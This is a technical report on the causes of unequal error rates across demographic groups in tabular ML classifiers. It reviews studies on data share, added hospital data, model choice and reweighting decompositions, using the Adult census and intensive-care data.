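Growing a dataset adds examples from every group at once. To separate the effect of a group's share from the effect of total size, Rolf and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and varied each group's share from 0% to 100%. They used 10,771 people from the Adult data, grouped by sex, and 3,897 students on online courses run by Harvard and MIT, grouped by whether they had at most a secondary education (16% of the data) or more. The task for the students was to predict who would earn a certificate.

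For both datasets, the random forests' average error over the whole population changed little across a wide range of mixes. Rolf and colleagues then fitted the scaling model described earlier, which separates the error that only a group's own examples reduce from the error that anyone's examples reduce. We can use their constants to compare the two kinds of data. (The constants in the paper give realistic error rates only if we read them as σ² and τ², so the table does that.)

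| Group | 300 → 3,000 of the group's own examples, total fixed | 300 → 3,000 examples in total, own number fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Women, Adult | error falls by 0.3 points | error falls by 1.1 points |
| Men, Adult | error falls by 0.8 points | error falls by 1.9 points |
| Students with at most a secondary education | AUC rises by 0.010 | AUC rises by 0.015 |
| Students with more education | AUC rises by 0.004 | AUC rises by 0.013 |

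Data from everyone mattered more than data from the group itself, probably because most of what the model has to learn is the same for both groups. For example, it can learn from either men's or women's records that managers earn more than cleaners.

Because this learning is shared, it barely narrows the gap between the groups. With the full Adult training data, the fitted curves give an overall error of 6.7% for women and 17.1% for men. With ten times as much data, the errors would be 6.4% and 16.6%, so the gap would shrink only from 10.4 to 10.2 percentage points.

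The constants are too uncertain to support anything more precise. The fitted error floor for women is zero, with a standard error of 5 points, which would make all of their error learnable. But under the same fit, a tenfold increase in the number of women would lower their error only from 6.6% to 6.3%, a decline too slow to distinguish from none in these data.

Rolf and colleagues also tested whether a pilot study could show which mix to collect. They fitted the curves to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and calculated the mix that should give the lowest error for the worse-served genre. On average, this mix worked better than equal numbers or population shares. But across ten repetitions, the recommended share of history reviews in a dataset of 40,000 ranged from almost zero to 82%.

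Giving more weight to the scarcer group had little effect on the random forests for either tabular dataset. This is probably because a deep tree keeps splitting until most people in a branch have the same outcome, and weights change a branch's prediction only if people with different outcomes remain in it. If pooling the groups had forced the forests into a compromise between them, weighting should have shifted that compromise and changed both groups' errors, so the result suggests that pooling wasn't the main problem. With image data, weighting helped most when one group was nearly absent from the training set, but a better mix of examples helped more.

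Groups also differ widely in how much they benefit from a larger share of the data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied the mix of groups in 10% steps for models that classify images and text. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not this stage of training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if this stage included none of them. Neither a group's share of the earlier training data nor the model's initial accuracy for that group reliably predicted how much the group would benefit, but the distance between the groups in the model's internal representations did. For tabular data, the closest equivalent is how similar the groups' features are, which determines how much a flexible model can learn about one group from the other.

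### Deleting records in a simulation

Akpinar and colleagues also used their synthetic data to test the effect of deleting records. They generated 30,000 training records, a fifth of them from a minority, with three features that affect the outcome differently in the two groups. They then damaged the minority's records in various ways and measured how often the trained model made the optimal prediction for minority members. Every model in the table had to have the same FPR and the same FNR across the two groups.

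| Change to the training data | Minority members with the optimal prediction |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 99% of minority records deleted | over 90% |
| 99% of minority records deleted | 69% |
| One of three features missing for the whole minority | 64% |
| Base rates of 50% in the minority and 80% in the majority | 42% |

Deleting minority records seriously reduced accuracy only when nearly all of them were removed. With 99% deleted, the model had to learn three slopes from about 60 people, even though a random 40% of outcomes contradicted the true rule. In this simple task, a few hundred or a few thousand examples were nearly as good as the full 6,000.

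No number of records could have repaired the missing feature. The true slopes for the minority were 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and the missing feature was the one with the slope of 0.5. Since the features are independent and equally varied, we can calculate how often a rule that uses only the other two agrees with the full rule:

1 − arccos(√(0.05/0.30))/π = 63%

The simulated model was already at this limit.

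The last row is better evidence about the constraint than about base rates, because optimal predictions rarely meet the constraint when base rates differ. Akpinar and colleagues had also deleted 40% of the minority's positive cases in that experiment. An unconstrained model might not have had the same problem.

When the researchers deleted only positive cases from the minority and kept the true base rates equal, the constraint helped, but only with a lot of data. With 300 training records, the constrained model made the optimal prediction for 84% of people, averaged over all levels of deletion. This rose to 94% with 3,000 records and 98% with 30,000. The model had only seven constants to estimate, but the high rate of random outcomes made the task unusually hard.

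### Adding patients from other hospitals

Outside simulations, developers who want more data often have to get it from another source. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) explains that combining data from several hospitals changes the mix of patients as well as the number, and the resulting model can perform worse than one trained on a smaller set from the hospital where it will be used.

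Tan, Shen and Chen tested this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 more training patients, from either the same hospital or one of the others, and measured how accuracy changed for each group. The table gives the results for logistic regression with the best, median and worst additions, averaged over the hospitals. The second figure in each cell is after recalibration, which used 200 further patients to adjust the scores to the observed outcome rates.

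| Change in accuracy (points), without / with recalibration | Best addition | Median addition | Worst addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | +4.2 / +3.4 | +0.6 / +1.5 | −4.1 / −5.9 |
| White patients | +2.3 / +2.8 | +0.7 / +2.2 | −3.4 / +1.2 |
| Other patients | +6.1 / +8.7 | +1.2 / +0.1 | −3.4 / −13.0 |

Tan and colleagues tested three possible predictors of which added data would help a group: how much the data raised the group's share of the training set, how many group members it included, and how closely those members resembled the group's patients at the target hospital. None had a statistically significant relationship with the change in accuracy for logistic regression or for a model built from decision trees.

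These null results are weak evidence that representation doesn't matter, because the test sets contained so few minority patients. Black patients make up between 1% and 52% of patients at the 12 hospitals, so a typical test set of 400 would include between 6 and 210 of them, with a median of about 37. In a group of 37, misclassifying one more patient lowers accuracy by 2.7 percentage points.

The study used five-fold validation. Even if that provided five separate test sets, the median hospital would have only about 185 Black test patients. If adding data changes the predictions for 10% of them, equally often for better and for worse, the change in accuracy has a standard error of √(0.1/185), or 2.3 points. Among 12 independent additions that made no real difference, the best would appear to raise accuracy by nearly 4 points and the worst to lower it by as much. The real comparisons share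 a baseline, which would narrow this range, but hospitals with fewer Black patients would widen it. Chance alone could therefore produce much of the range from +4.2 to −4.1.

The effects the study was meant to detect may also be small. Adding 1,000 patients from the hospital with the largest share of Black patients to 1,000 from a hospital where 7% of patients are Black raises the number of Black patients from about 70 to 590. In the Adult data, tenfold increases in a group's own examples reduced its error by less than a point, and this study could easily have missed an effect that small. Tan and colleagues also repeated the analysis with patients from another database, but each test there used only nine combinations of departments, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.67 to be significant.

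The one exception was a neural network designed for sequences, where all three measures were significantly related to accuracy for Black patients. Black patients are the largest minority group in the study, so a real effect would be easiest to detect among them. But the study tested several models, groups and measures, so some significant results are likely by chance.

A fourth measure was more closely related to accuracy. It is the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will have the outcome and the share that does. Additions that reduced this discrepancy for a minority group tended to raise its accuracy. Part of the relationship is arithmetic, since both quantities depend on the same errors:

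discrepancy = |false positives − false negatives| / number of patients

error = (false positives + false negatives) / number of patients

The discrepancy can never exceed the error, so a model with a discrepancy of 10% can be at most 90% accurate. But a low discrepancy doesn't guarantee a low error. With 10 false positives and 10 false negatives among 100 patients, the discrepancy is zero but the error is 20%. Tan and colleagues also calculated the discrepancy on the test patients. A hospital choosing between sources would need a separate sample of its own patients with known outcomes, including enough from the minority group.

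Even so, the measure suggests a plausible reason why added data can do harm. If 5% of a group's patients die in one hospital and 15% in another, adding patients from the second can make the model predict too many deaths in the first. Recalibration is meant to correct such errors. After recalibration, even the worst addition produced a gain for white patients, but for patients recorded as "Other" the loss grew from 3.4 points to 13. Most of the 200 patients used for recalibration were probably white, so the adjustment may have fitted them and made predictions worse for smaller groups.

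### Representative samples and less equal models

Training data that matches the population more closely can make errors less equal, which would be surprising if gaps came mainly from under-representation. In *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) simulated studies that recruit people from several sites. More representative datasets frequently led to less fair models, and over-sampling an under-represented group could increase the bias against it. They also tested a method that repeatedly looks for the group with the lowest AUC and recruits from the site with the most members of that group. Methods designed to make models fairer in this way often ended up over-sampling the majority. This makes sense if the majority is sometimes harder to predict, as men are for overall error in the Adult data.

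The same paper describes a case where better representation did help. The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 with almost entirely white participants, and the risk formula based on it was inaccurate for other groups. When researchers re-estimated the weights of the same risk factors using data from racially diverse participants, the predictions were about equally good across racial groups. The original data had almost no examples of those other groups, whereas most of the experiments above started with hundreds or thousands.

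### Tree ensembles and methods built for fairness

Developers can change the model instead of the data. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared 17 types of model on eight tabular datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and two large sets of US census records. They trained more than 340,000 versions with different settings. Each dataset had four groups, defined by two attributes such as race and sex.

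Some of the models were trained with methods designed to help the worst-off group. Distributionally robust optimisation, for example, trains a neural network to minimise the error on the part of the data where it does worst. Other models were ordinary tree ensembles, such as random forests, which minimise the average error.

The tree ensembles did at least as well as models built for robustness or fairness on overall accuracy, accuracy for the worst-off group and the gap in accuracy between groups. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost, a popular tree method, was significantly better than two of the robust methods in both overall and worst-group accuracy. Only two specialised methods had higher worst-group accuracy than the trees on any dataset, and neither difference was statistically significant. The specialised methods often did well on one measure and badly on another.

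Better models therefore helped every group, including the worst-off, but did not make predictions equally accurate across groups. In the examples that Gardner and colleagues plotted, XGBoost and the robust methods offered similar combinations of overall and worst-group accuracy. When such different methods reach similar limits, the cause is probably the data. One of the census datasets has almost 500,000 records, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the limit there.

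The robust methods in this comparison used neural networks, which often do worse than trees on tabular data, so part of the trees' advantage may have nothing to do with fairness. The main measures also count all errors together, so they don't show whether the FNR gaps narrowed.

### Pretrained models for tables

A newer type of model learns from many other tables before it is applied to the data at hand. TabPFN, the best known, is a neural network trained on millions of synthetic datasets. For a new task, it takes the training records as input and predicts outcomes for new people without further training. Because it doesn't have to learn everything from the training records, it might help when a group has few of them.

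*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) compares TabPFN with logistic regression, random forests and a small neural network on four datasets. The gap is the larger of the differences in false positive rate and false negative rate between groups, averaged over two attributes such as race and sex. The table shows results for 500 training records, first for a random sample and then after the researchers deleted 70% of one subgroup, such as women with long working hours in the Adult data.

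| Logistic regression / TabPFN | Accuracy, random sample | Gap, random sample | Gap after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 83% / 86% | 25 / 29 points | 37 / 34 points |
| Bank customers | 94% / 99% | 43 / 49 points | 33 / 18 points |
| Law students | 90% / 90% | 41 / 49 points | 27 / 33 points |
| Heart patients | 86% / 98% | 18 / 4 points | 13 / 8 points |

TabPFN was more accurate than logistic regression on three of the four datasets, but its gap was also wider on three. The exception is the heart data, where the results are doubtful. The paper lists 303 patients but describes training samples of 500, so either the listed size is wrong or some patients appear more than once. If the same patients are in both the training and test data, that could also explain why accuracy was so high.

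Deleting people from the data didn't consistently widen the gaps either. In the Adult data, the gap widened for every model. For bank customers and law students, it narrowed for every model, even though the deleted law students were minority students with high test scores.

More data appeared to narrow the gaps for bank customers. With the full dataset of 5,000, TabPFN's gaps were 9 and 14 points for the two attributes, compared with an average of 49 points in the smaller sample, though its accuracy was 99% both times. Logistic regression still had a gap of 58 points for one of the attributes. We would expect misfit to produce a gap that persists in a rigid model but shrinks in flexible ones, although the small samples make each of these figures uncertain.

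In the Adult data, by contrast, TabPFN's gap widened somewhat as the training set grew. This test is limited because the researchers gave the model at most 5,000 records at a time, however many were available. Liu and colleagues conclude that TabPFN's improvements in fairness are moderate and inconsistent.

Other researchers add separate measures to make these models fairer. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested ways of adjusting the data before prediction and found that TabPFN generally offered a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than two similar models. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead builds group fairness into pretraining, so the model needs no adjustment for each new task.

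### What the results imply for each explanation

Limited data matters most when a group has almost no examples, as in the Framingham study or the simulation with 60 minority members. When a group has thousands of examples, limited data usually explains only part of a gap. If Chen and colleagues' floor is right, it accounts for about 2 of the 6 points in the FNR gap between women and men in the full Adult data. The intensive-care study doesn't contradict this, because it could not have detected an effect that small.

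Fitting one model to groups that differ is mainly a problem for rigid models. This is probably part of why logistic regression kept a wide gap for bank customers when the other models did not. Tree ensembles, which are more flexible, are already the usual choice for tabular data, so this part of the gap may be easy to avoid in many applications. A flexible model can still fail if it has neither the group attribute nor good substitutes for it.

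Base rates and uninformative features can account for gaps that level off, such as the FPR gap in the Adult data. In Blattner and Nelson's mortgage study, neither more flexible models nor equal numbers of training examples removed the difference in accuracy, which also suggests that uninformative features contribute. But a gap that levels off above zero doesn't show which cause is responsible, because different base rates, noisy features, wrong records and a model that is too rigid can all produce one.

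All of these experiments except the simulations measured errors against recorded outcomes. If the recorded outcomes are wrong more often for one group, the measured gap can shrink as the dataset grows while the true gap stays the same or widens.

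## Telling the explanations apart in real data

The size of an error gap is weak evidence of its cause, but the five explanations predict different results on other checks. The table lists these predictions for the group each explanation concerns, such as the smaller group or the one with noisier features.

| Explanation | Calibration within the group | AUC | FPR and FNR | More rows, same proportions | Separate model for the group | New features |
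|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Off in a different way after each retraining | Lower | Both higher, unless nearly everyone is on one side of the threshold | Gap shrinks | Often worse | Little help, and more to learn |
| One model fitted to groups that differ | Off in the same way each time | Often lower | One higher, one lower if the model misstates the group's risk | Gap levels off | Gap shrinks if the group has enough examples | Help if they account for the difference |
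| Different base rates | Good | Similar | Higher base rate: higher FPR, lower FNR | No change | Little change | Close the gap only if prediction becomes nearly perfect |
| Less informative features | Good if the model can discount them | Lower | Both higher at a middling threshold, mainly one at an extreme threshold | No change | Better calibration, similar AUC | Gap shrinks if they add information about the group |
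| Wrong records | Good when checked against the records | High or low | Any pattern | True errors stay or grow | Can copy the wrong records more closely | Can copy the wrong records more closely |

### Where the predictions overlap

A shortage of examples and uninformative features both lower a group's AUC, and both can raise its FPR and FNR together. Retraining on larger samples from the group distinguishes the two, because extra examples reduce only the errors caused by a shortage.

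Uninformative features can also produce a pattern of errors similar to that of a lower base rate. In the hiring example, the groups had equal base rates, but the group with the noisier test had a much higher FNR and a slightly lower FPR for the most demanding job. Comparing the groups' AUCs distinguishes the two causes in that example.

If a group-blind model can't give less weight to noisy features, it is miscalibrated for the group with noisier features, just as it would be if the true relation between features and outcome differed between groups. Fitting a separate model for that group corrects the calibration in both cases. If the group's AUC is still low afterwards, its features probably contain less information about the outcome.

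Wrong records are the hardest explanation to detect. When the features predict which "yes" cases went unrecorded, the model can look exactly like a calibrated model for a group with a lower base rate. In other cases, wrong records cause no gap. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes experiments with medical images in which researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. Where the images did not clearly reveal the group, accuracy measured against the correct labels did not fall significantly.

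Auditors can also misread the FNR as independent of the base rate. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined subgroups of patients with chest images, in which the prevalence of an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61%. Sensitivity (one minus the FNR) ranged from 0.10 to 0.98, and the paper concludes that prevalence alone can't explain the disparities. Because sensitivity usually rises with prevalence at a fixed threshold, the AUCs are better evidence. They ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, but only one subgroup's AUC differed significantly.

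These comparisons are useful only if the gap itself is real. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports true positive rates by race for diabetes patients that are based on 43 readmissions in one group and 31 in another. The study also ran the same models under different numerical settings, which can change a score slightly. The verdict changed with the settings in 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail tests whose confidence interval contained the 5-point limit, and in none of the other 43 tests.

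### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues start from causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. In some graphs the features cause the outcome, as education affects income, and in others the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. For each direction, groups can differ in two simple ways.

| What differs between groups | What is the same | Optimal group-blind scores | Optimal scores with the group attribute |
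|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Outcome given features | Calibrated within groups; FPR and FNR can differ | The same |
| Outcome given features | Features | Miscalibrated; FPR and FNR can differ | Calibrated; FPR and FNR can differ |
| Base rate | Features given outcome | Miscalibrated; FPR and FNR equal | Calibrated; FPR and FNR can differ |
| Features given outcome | Base rate | Miscalibrated; FPR and FNR can differ | Calibrated; FPR and FNR can differ |

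In none of the four cases does optimal prediction guarantee equal performance on every measure. The third row may seem surprising, since different base rates usually push FPRs and FNRs apart. We can see what happens with the numbers that Pfohl and colleagues use in a simulation. Two equally large groups have base rates of 50% and 10%. In both, a single feature is normally distributed with a variance of 1 and has a mean of 1 among people with the outcome and −1 among people without it. At a threshold of 0.5, the optimal models have these error rates:

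| Model | FPR, 50% / 10% group | FNR, 50% / 10% group | Overall error, 50% / 10% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 7.7% / 7.7% | 28% / 28% | 18.0% / 9.8% |
| With the group attribute | 15.9% / 1.8% | 16% / 54% | 15.9% / 7.0% |

The group-blind model applies one cut-off to a feature that has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, so both groups have the same FPR and the same FNR. But its scores are badly miscalibrated. Among people with a score of 0.5, 70% of one group and 21% of the other have the outcome. Adding group membership to the model corrects the scores and lowers both groups' overall error, but creates gaps between the groups of 14 percentage points in FPR and 38 in FNR. So equal FPRs and FNRs don't rule out a difference in base rates, and a gap can appear because the model improved.

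### Reweighting the population to match a group

The graph behind a real dataset is usually unknown. Pfohl and colleagues therefore test which difference accounts for a gap, using a method that builds on earlier work on changes between training and deployment:

1. Choose what to hold constant: the features, the outcome or the score.
2. Train a second model that uses only this information to estimate the probability that a person belongs to group a.
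3. Calculate the first model's performance over the whole population, weighting each person by that probability. The weighted population then has the same mix of features, outcomes or scores as group a.
4. Subtract this figure from the model's actual performance in group a.

In symbols, with mᵢ for the performance measure for person i and wᵢ for the weight, the result is

Tₐ = average of mᵢ in group a − Σwᵢmᵢ / Σwᵢ

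If Tₐ is zero, the difference in whatever was held constant accounts for the gap between the group and the population.

In the made-up table at the start of this report, Group B's overall error rate was 14% and the whole population's was 22%. Group B makes up one ninth of the people with a score of 0.8, one ninth of those with 0.4 and two thirds of those with 0.1. If we weight each person by Group B's share of the people with their score, the population's error rate is also 14%, so T is zero. Group B has a lower error rate only because a larger share of its members have low scores.

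Holding the features constant for a group-blind model tests whether people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in every group. In an earlier example, everyone had the same features, but the chance of the outcome differed by group. The model was wrong for 30% of group A and 60% of group B, or 40% overall. Because everyone had the same features, reweighting changes nothing, so T is −10 points for group A and +20 for group B. Holding the scores constant tests whether people with the same score have the same risk in every group.

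T is smaller for the larger group because the population includes the group itself. If the features almost always reveal each person's group, each group is compared mainly with itself, so T is close to zero however different the groups are.

### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues simulated the four simple differences, two combinations of them, and a case where the features nearly reveal the group. For each, they trained boosted trees on 50,000 simulated people and tested them on 20,000. The results largely matched the theory. For group-blind models, holding the features constant removed the performance gap between groups only when the groups differed in features alone or when the features revealed the group. Holding the outcome constant removed it only when the groups differed in base rate alone. Holding the scores constant removed it when the scores were calibrated in every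 group.

They then applied the method to census records from California, for which the true graph is unknown. One model predicted who earned more than $50,000, and the other predicted which people under a certain income had public health insurance. The base rate for income ranged from 20% for Hispanic people to 50% for white people, and for insurance from 29% for Asian people to 51% for Black people.

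Differences in features explained more of the error gaps in the income task than in the insurance task. In the income data, the groups' errors differ largely because their members have different jobs, hours and education. In the insurance data, people with the same recorded features but different race or ethnicity more often have different chances of being insured than such people have of earning a high income in the income data. This fits the earlier finding that adding race and ethnicity improved the insurance predictions more than the income predictions.

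A difference of this kind may come from a variable that nobody recorded. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes such differences, which are common in tabular data, to missing variables and hidden confounders. In that case, the race attribute is a proxy for something that a new column could record directly.

### When poor fit passes for a real difference

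Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can make a poorly fitted model look like a real difference between groups. Suppose a model is wrong for 40% of people over 60 and 10% of younger people, whichever group they belong to. If 80% of group B and 20% of group A are over 60, the error rates are 34% for group B and 16% for group A. Reweighting the population to match group B's ages gives an error rate of 34%, so age appears to explain the whole gap. But if a better model were wrong for only 15% of people over 60, the error rates would be 14% and 11%. Most of the original gap came from the first model's poor predictions for older people, perhaps because its training data included too few of them.

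Holding the scores constant doesn't solve this problem, because a poor model can still be calibrated. For example, the bank that used only zip codes would pass a calibration test.

The test is also unreliable when a person's outcome affects whether they enter the data. In another of the paper's simulations, people without the outcome had an 80% chance of inclusion, while people with it had a 50% chance in one group and a 25% chance in the other. Among people with a true risk of 50%, the recorded risk would be 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model can be perfectly calibrated to these data and still understate the risk in both groups, by more in the second, and no one could detect this from the selected data alone.

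### Dividing a gap into percentage points

The method that Pfohl and colleagues adapted comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It divides a difference in error between two populations into three parts. To apply it to two groups, let S be a shared population, made up mostly of people whose features are common in both groups:

error in B − error in A = (A's error on S − A's error) + (B's error on S − A's error on S) + (B's error − B's error on S)

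The middle part compares people with the same features, so it measures the effect of differences in how features relate to outcomes. The other two parts come from differences in the features themselves.

Suppose group A is 80% employees and 20% self-employed, and group B is the reverse. An income model is wrong for 10% of employees in both groups, and for 30% of the self-employed in group A and 40% in group B. The overall error rates are 14% for group A and 34% for group B, a gap of 20 points. In the shared population, which is half employees and half self-employed, the error rates are 20% for group A and 25% for group B. The gap is therefore the sum of 6 points between group A's own rate and its shared-population rate, 5 points between the two groups in the shared population, and 9 points between group B's shared-population rate and its own rate. The first and last parts come from differences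 in features, which account for 15 points, and the remaining 5 come from differences in the relation between features and outcome.

The split depends on the population used for the comparison. The relation would account for 8 points with group B's mix of jobs, but only 2 with group A's. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions changed little when they defined the shared population differently, but all their definitions give more weight to the kinds of people who are common in both groups.

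They tested the method by predicting who was employed in US census data, after creating a known problem in the training data each time.

| Problem in the training data | Largest part of the drop in accuracy | Remedy | Accuracy on the target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| From West Virginia, without education; target is Maryland | Relation between features and outcome | Add education | 61% → 70% |
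| Only people aged 25 or under | People the model had rarely seen | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | Harder cases that the training data did contain | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

In each case, the remedy suggested by the diagnosis worked. The first case also shows how a missing column can make two populations appear to follow different rules, in this case because people in Maryland tend to be more educated. But the researchers had created the problems themselves, and they report only the remedy that matched each diagnosis, so we can't tell whether another would have worked as well.

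*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) divides each part of the performance gap further among individual variables, without requiring a causal graph. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for the subgroups in which a change in features or outcomes reduced performance the most. An expert has to set the minimum subgroup size and the minimum drop in performance in advance.

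### Women's and men's incomes

The most thoroughly studied error gap is in the Adult census data. Chen and colleagues trained a group-blind random forest on 80% of the 32,561 records and tested it on the rest.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 67% | 33% |
| Income above $50,000 (base rate) | 30% | 10% |
| FNR | 38.8% ± 2.6 | 44.8% ± 6.4 |
| FPR | 11.1% ± 1.1 | 3.3% ± 0.8 |
| FNR among managers and executives | 15.7% | 41.2% |
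| FNR in other occupations | 46.1% | 54.3% |

The paper reports that overall error is 8.5 ± 6.9 percentage points higher for men than for women. The base rates and error rates in the table imply an overall error of about 19% for men and 7% for women. This 12-point gap is within the interval and matches the gap Cooper and colleagues found with random forests.

The base-rate explanation fits this pattern best. Men have the higher base rate, the higher FPR and the lower FNR. If women had the same PPV and FNR as men, Chouldechova's identity would give them an FPR of 2.9%, close to the actual 3.3%. The PPVs implied by the table are also similar, at 70% for men and 65% for women.

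The FNR gap is less certain. With these intervals, the difference is 6 ± 7 points, so this test alone doesn't rule out equal FNRs. A shortage of high-earning women probably explains part of the gap, since the gap narrowed as the training set grew. The model's rigidity is unlikely to be a major cause, because logistic regression and decision trees gave similar results.

Chen and colleagues also estimated the irreducible error in three ways. One uses a nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts a person's outcome from the most similar people in the data. With unlimited data, the error of the simplest version of this rule is at least the irreducible error and at most about twice it, so the irreducible error lies between about half the rule's error and all of it.

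| Estimated irreducible error | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 10–19% | 4–7% |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.1–4.0% | 0.1–2.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | up to 29% | up to 13% |

All three methods give higher noise estimates for men, and Chen and colleagues suggest that noise may contribute substantially to the gap. But the estimates contradict each other, because the highest Bhattacharyya estimate for men is below the lowest nearest-neighbour estimate for men. The Mahalanobis bound for women is uninformative, because predicting "no" for every woman would be wrong only 10% of the time.

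Always predicting "no" would be wrong for 30% of men and 10% of women, so women have less room for error. Men's higher irreducible error therefore doesn't mean that the features are less informative about men. The random forest removes about a third of this rule's errors for men and a quarter for women. To find out whose incomes the features predict better, we would need the AUC for each sex, which the paper doesn't report.

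Managers have the widest FNR gap, at 25 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features may explain more of the variation in pay among male managers, and that more detailed job categories could help. Base rates offer a simpler explanation. In other occupations, 26% of men and 9% of women have high incomes. Managers make up 12% of the whole sample. If they also make up 12% of each sex, the overall base rates imply that around 60% of male managers and perhaps a quarter of female managers have high incomes. A calibrated model would then predict high incomes for most male managers and correctly identify most of the high earners among them. If this explanation is right, male managers should also have a much higher FPR than female managers, but the paper gives no FPRs for managers.

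The women's figures are also inconsistent. An FNR of 44.8% for all women would require nearly three quarters of high-earning women to be managers, but the base rates imply about a quarter. The figures by occupation may come from a different model or test sample. If they are right, the FNR for all women is about 51%, and the gap is 12 points instead of 6.

### Why Adult is a weak guide

The $50,000 cutoff strongly affects these results. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the data to a 1994 US survey and found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A logistic regression was correct for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Ding and colleagues say that models are not typically more accurate for historically disadvantaged groups. It happens here because almost 90% of people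 in each of these groups earned less than $50,000, so predicting an income below the cutoff is usually correct.

"Retiring Adult" reconstructed the UCI Adult dataset with exact incomes and moved the income cut-off between $6,000 and about $70,000. Accuracy and the gap in true positive rates both varied substantially. At high cut-offs, so few people earned more than the cut-off that the confidence intervals became very wide. The main cause of the gap at $50,000 may therefore matter less at $25,000, even for the same people and features.

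Ding and colleagues also built larger datasets from newer surveys. The table compares boosted trees trained on their reconstruction of Adult with boosted trees trained on the new income data, with true positive rates converted to FNRs.

| | 1994 data | 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| FNR, white people | 42.0% | 33.5% |
| FNR, Black people | 53.5% | 48.3% |
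| FNR gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The gap was wider in a dataset 32 times as large. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the survey, features and value of $50,000 had also changed. But with 1.6 million records, a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the main cause of a 15-point gap. Ding and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal base rates and to outcomes that the features can't fully predict. They believe well-tuned tree ensembles are close to optimal on these data, though they leave open how close. If they are right, poor fit is less of a concern for Pfohl and colleagues' census results, which use the same kind of data.

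### Deaths in intensive care

Base rates explain less in the intensive-care study by Chen and colleagues, where Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates but very different error rates. The model was a logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words in the clinical notes.

The study measured error as the average probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, not as an FPR or FNR. A patient who survived with a predicted risk of death of 0.3 counts as an error of 0.3. This measure depends strongly on the death rate. If a model gave every patient in a group the group's death rate p as a score, the average error would be 2p(1 − p). The table gives this figure for each group, along with the model's ordinary error rate for patients whose notes suggested cancer.

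| Group | Patients | Death rate | Average error if everyone's score is the death rate | Error rate, cancer notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 832 | 10.3% | 18% | 12% |
| Black | 2,327 | 10.9% | 19% | 25% |
| White | 18,377 | 13.4% | 23% | 19% |
| Asian | 583 | 14.2% | 24% | 22% |
| Other | 3,761 | 18.4% | 30% | 30% |

The model's average error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who also had the lowest death rate, and highest for patients recorded as "Other", who had the highest death rate. Base rates could therefore explain much of the difference between these two groups. They can't explain the difference between Hispanic and Black patients, because the death rates alone would produce a gap of only about one point.

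A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, since there are nearly three times as many Black patients as Hispanic patients. Errors in the recorded deaths are also unlikely, because hospitals know which patients died there. The remaining possible causes are that the notes contain less information about Black patients' risk, or that the words in them relate to risk differently in the two groups. AUCs and calibration curves for each group would help separate these causes, but the paper gives only a single AUC of 0.81 for all patients.

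The size of the difference depends on the measure. The confidence intervals for the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) mostly overlap across groups. Only 86 Hispanic patients died, so if a quarter of them are in the test set, an FNR of 50% would have an interval of about ±21 points. Asian patients were an exception, with a high FPR and a low FNR. That could mean the model overstates their risk, which would suggest poor fit more than noise.

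These results may not carry over to tables of patient data. Unlike a laboratory value, a note contains what a doctor or nurse chose to write, so the amount and kind of information can vary between patients.

### Removing features one at a time

Another way to divide a gap is to remove features and measure how much the gap shrinks. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (Boddupalli, 2026) did this using 1.3 million LendingClub loans and a boosted-tree model that predicted which borrowers would default. The table compares borrowers earning more than $100,000 with those earning less than $50,000.

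| Features removed | FNR, high income | FNR, low income | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 27.2% | 16.9 points |
| Income | 38.7% | 31.2% | 7.5 points |
| Income and interest rate | 40.8% | 37.2% | 3.6 points |

The figures are consistent with one another, and a smaller gap also appeared in held-out data and with logistic regression. Boddupalli attributes about half of the original gap to the direct use of income and part of the rest to human bias in the interest rates.

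The evidence for bias is weak. Calibration was nearly identical across income groups, so the model didn't systematically understate the risk of high earners compared with others. If high earners default less often, a calibrated model will miss more of their defaults, but the paper doesn't report default rates by income. High earners who defaulted had received slightly lower interest rates than low earners who defaulted (medians of 14.5% and 15.3%), but lenders may still have judged the risk of high earners correctly on average.

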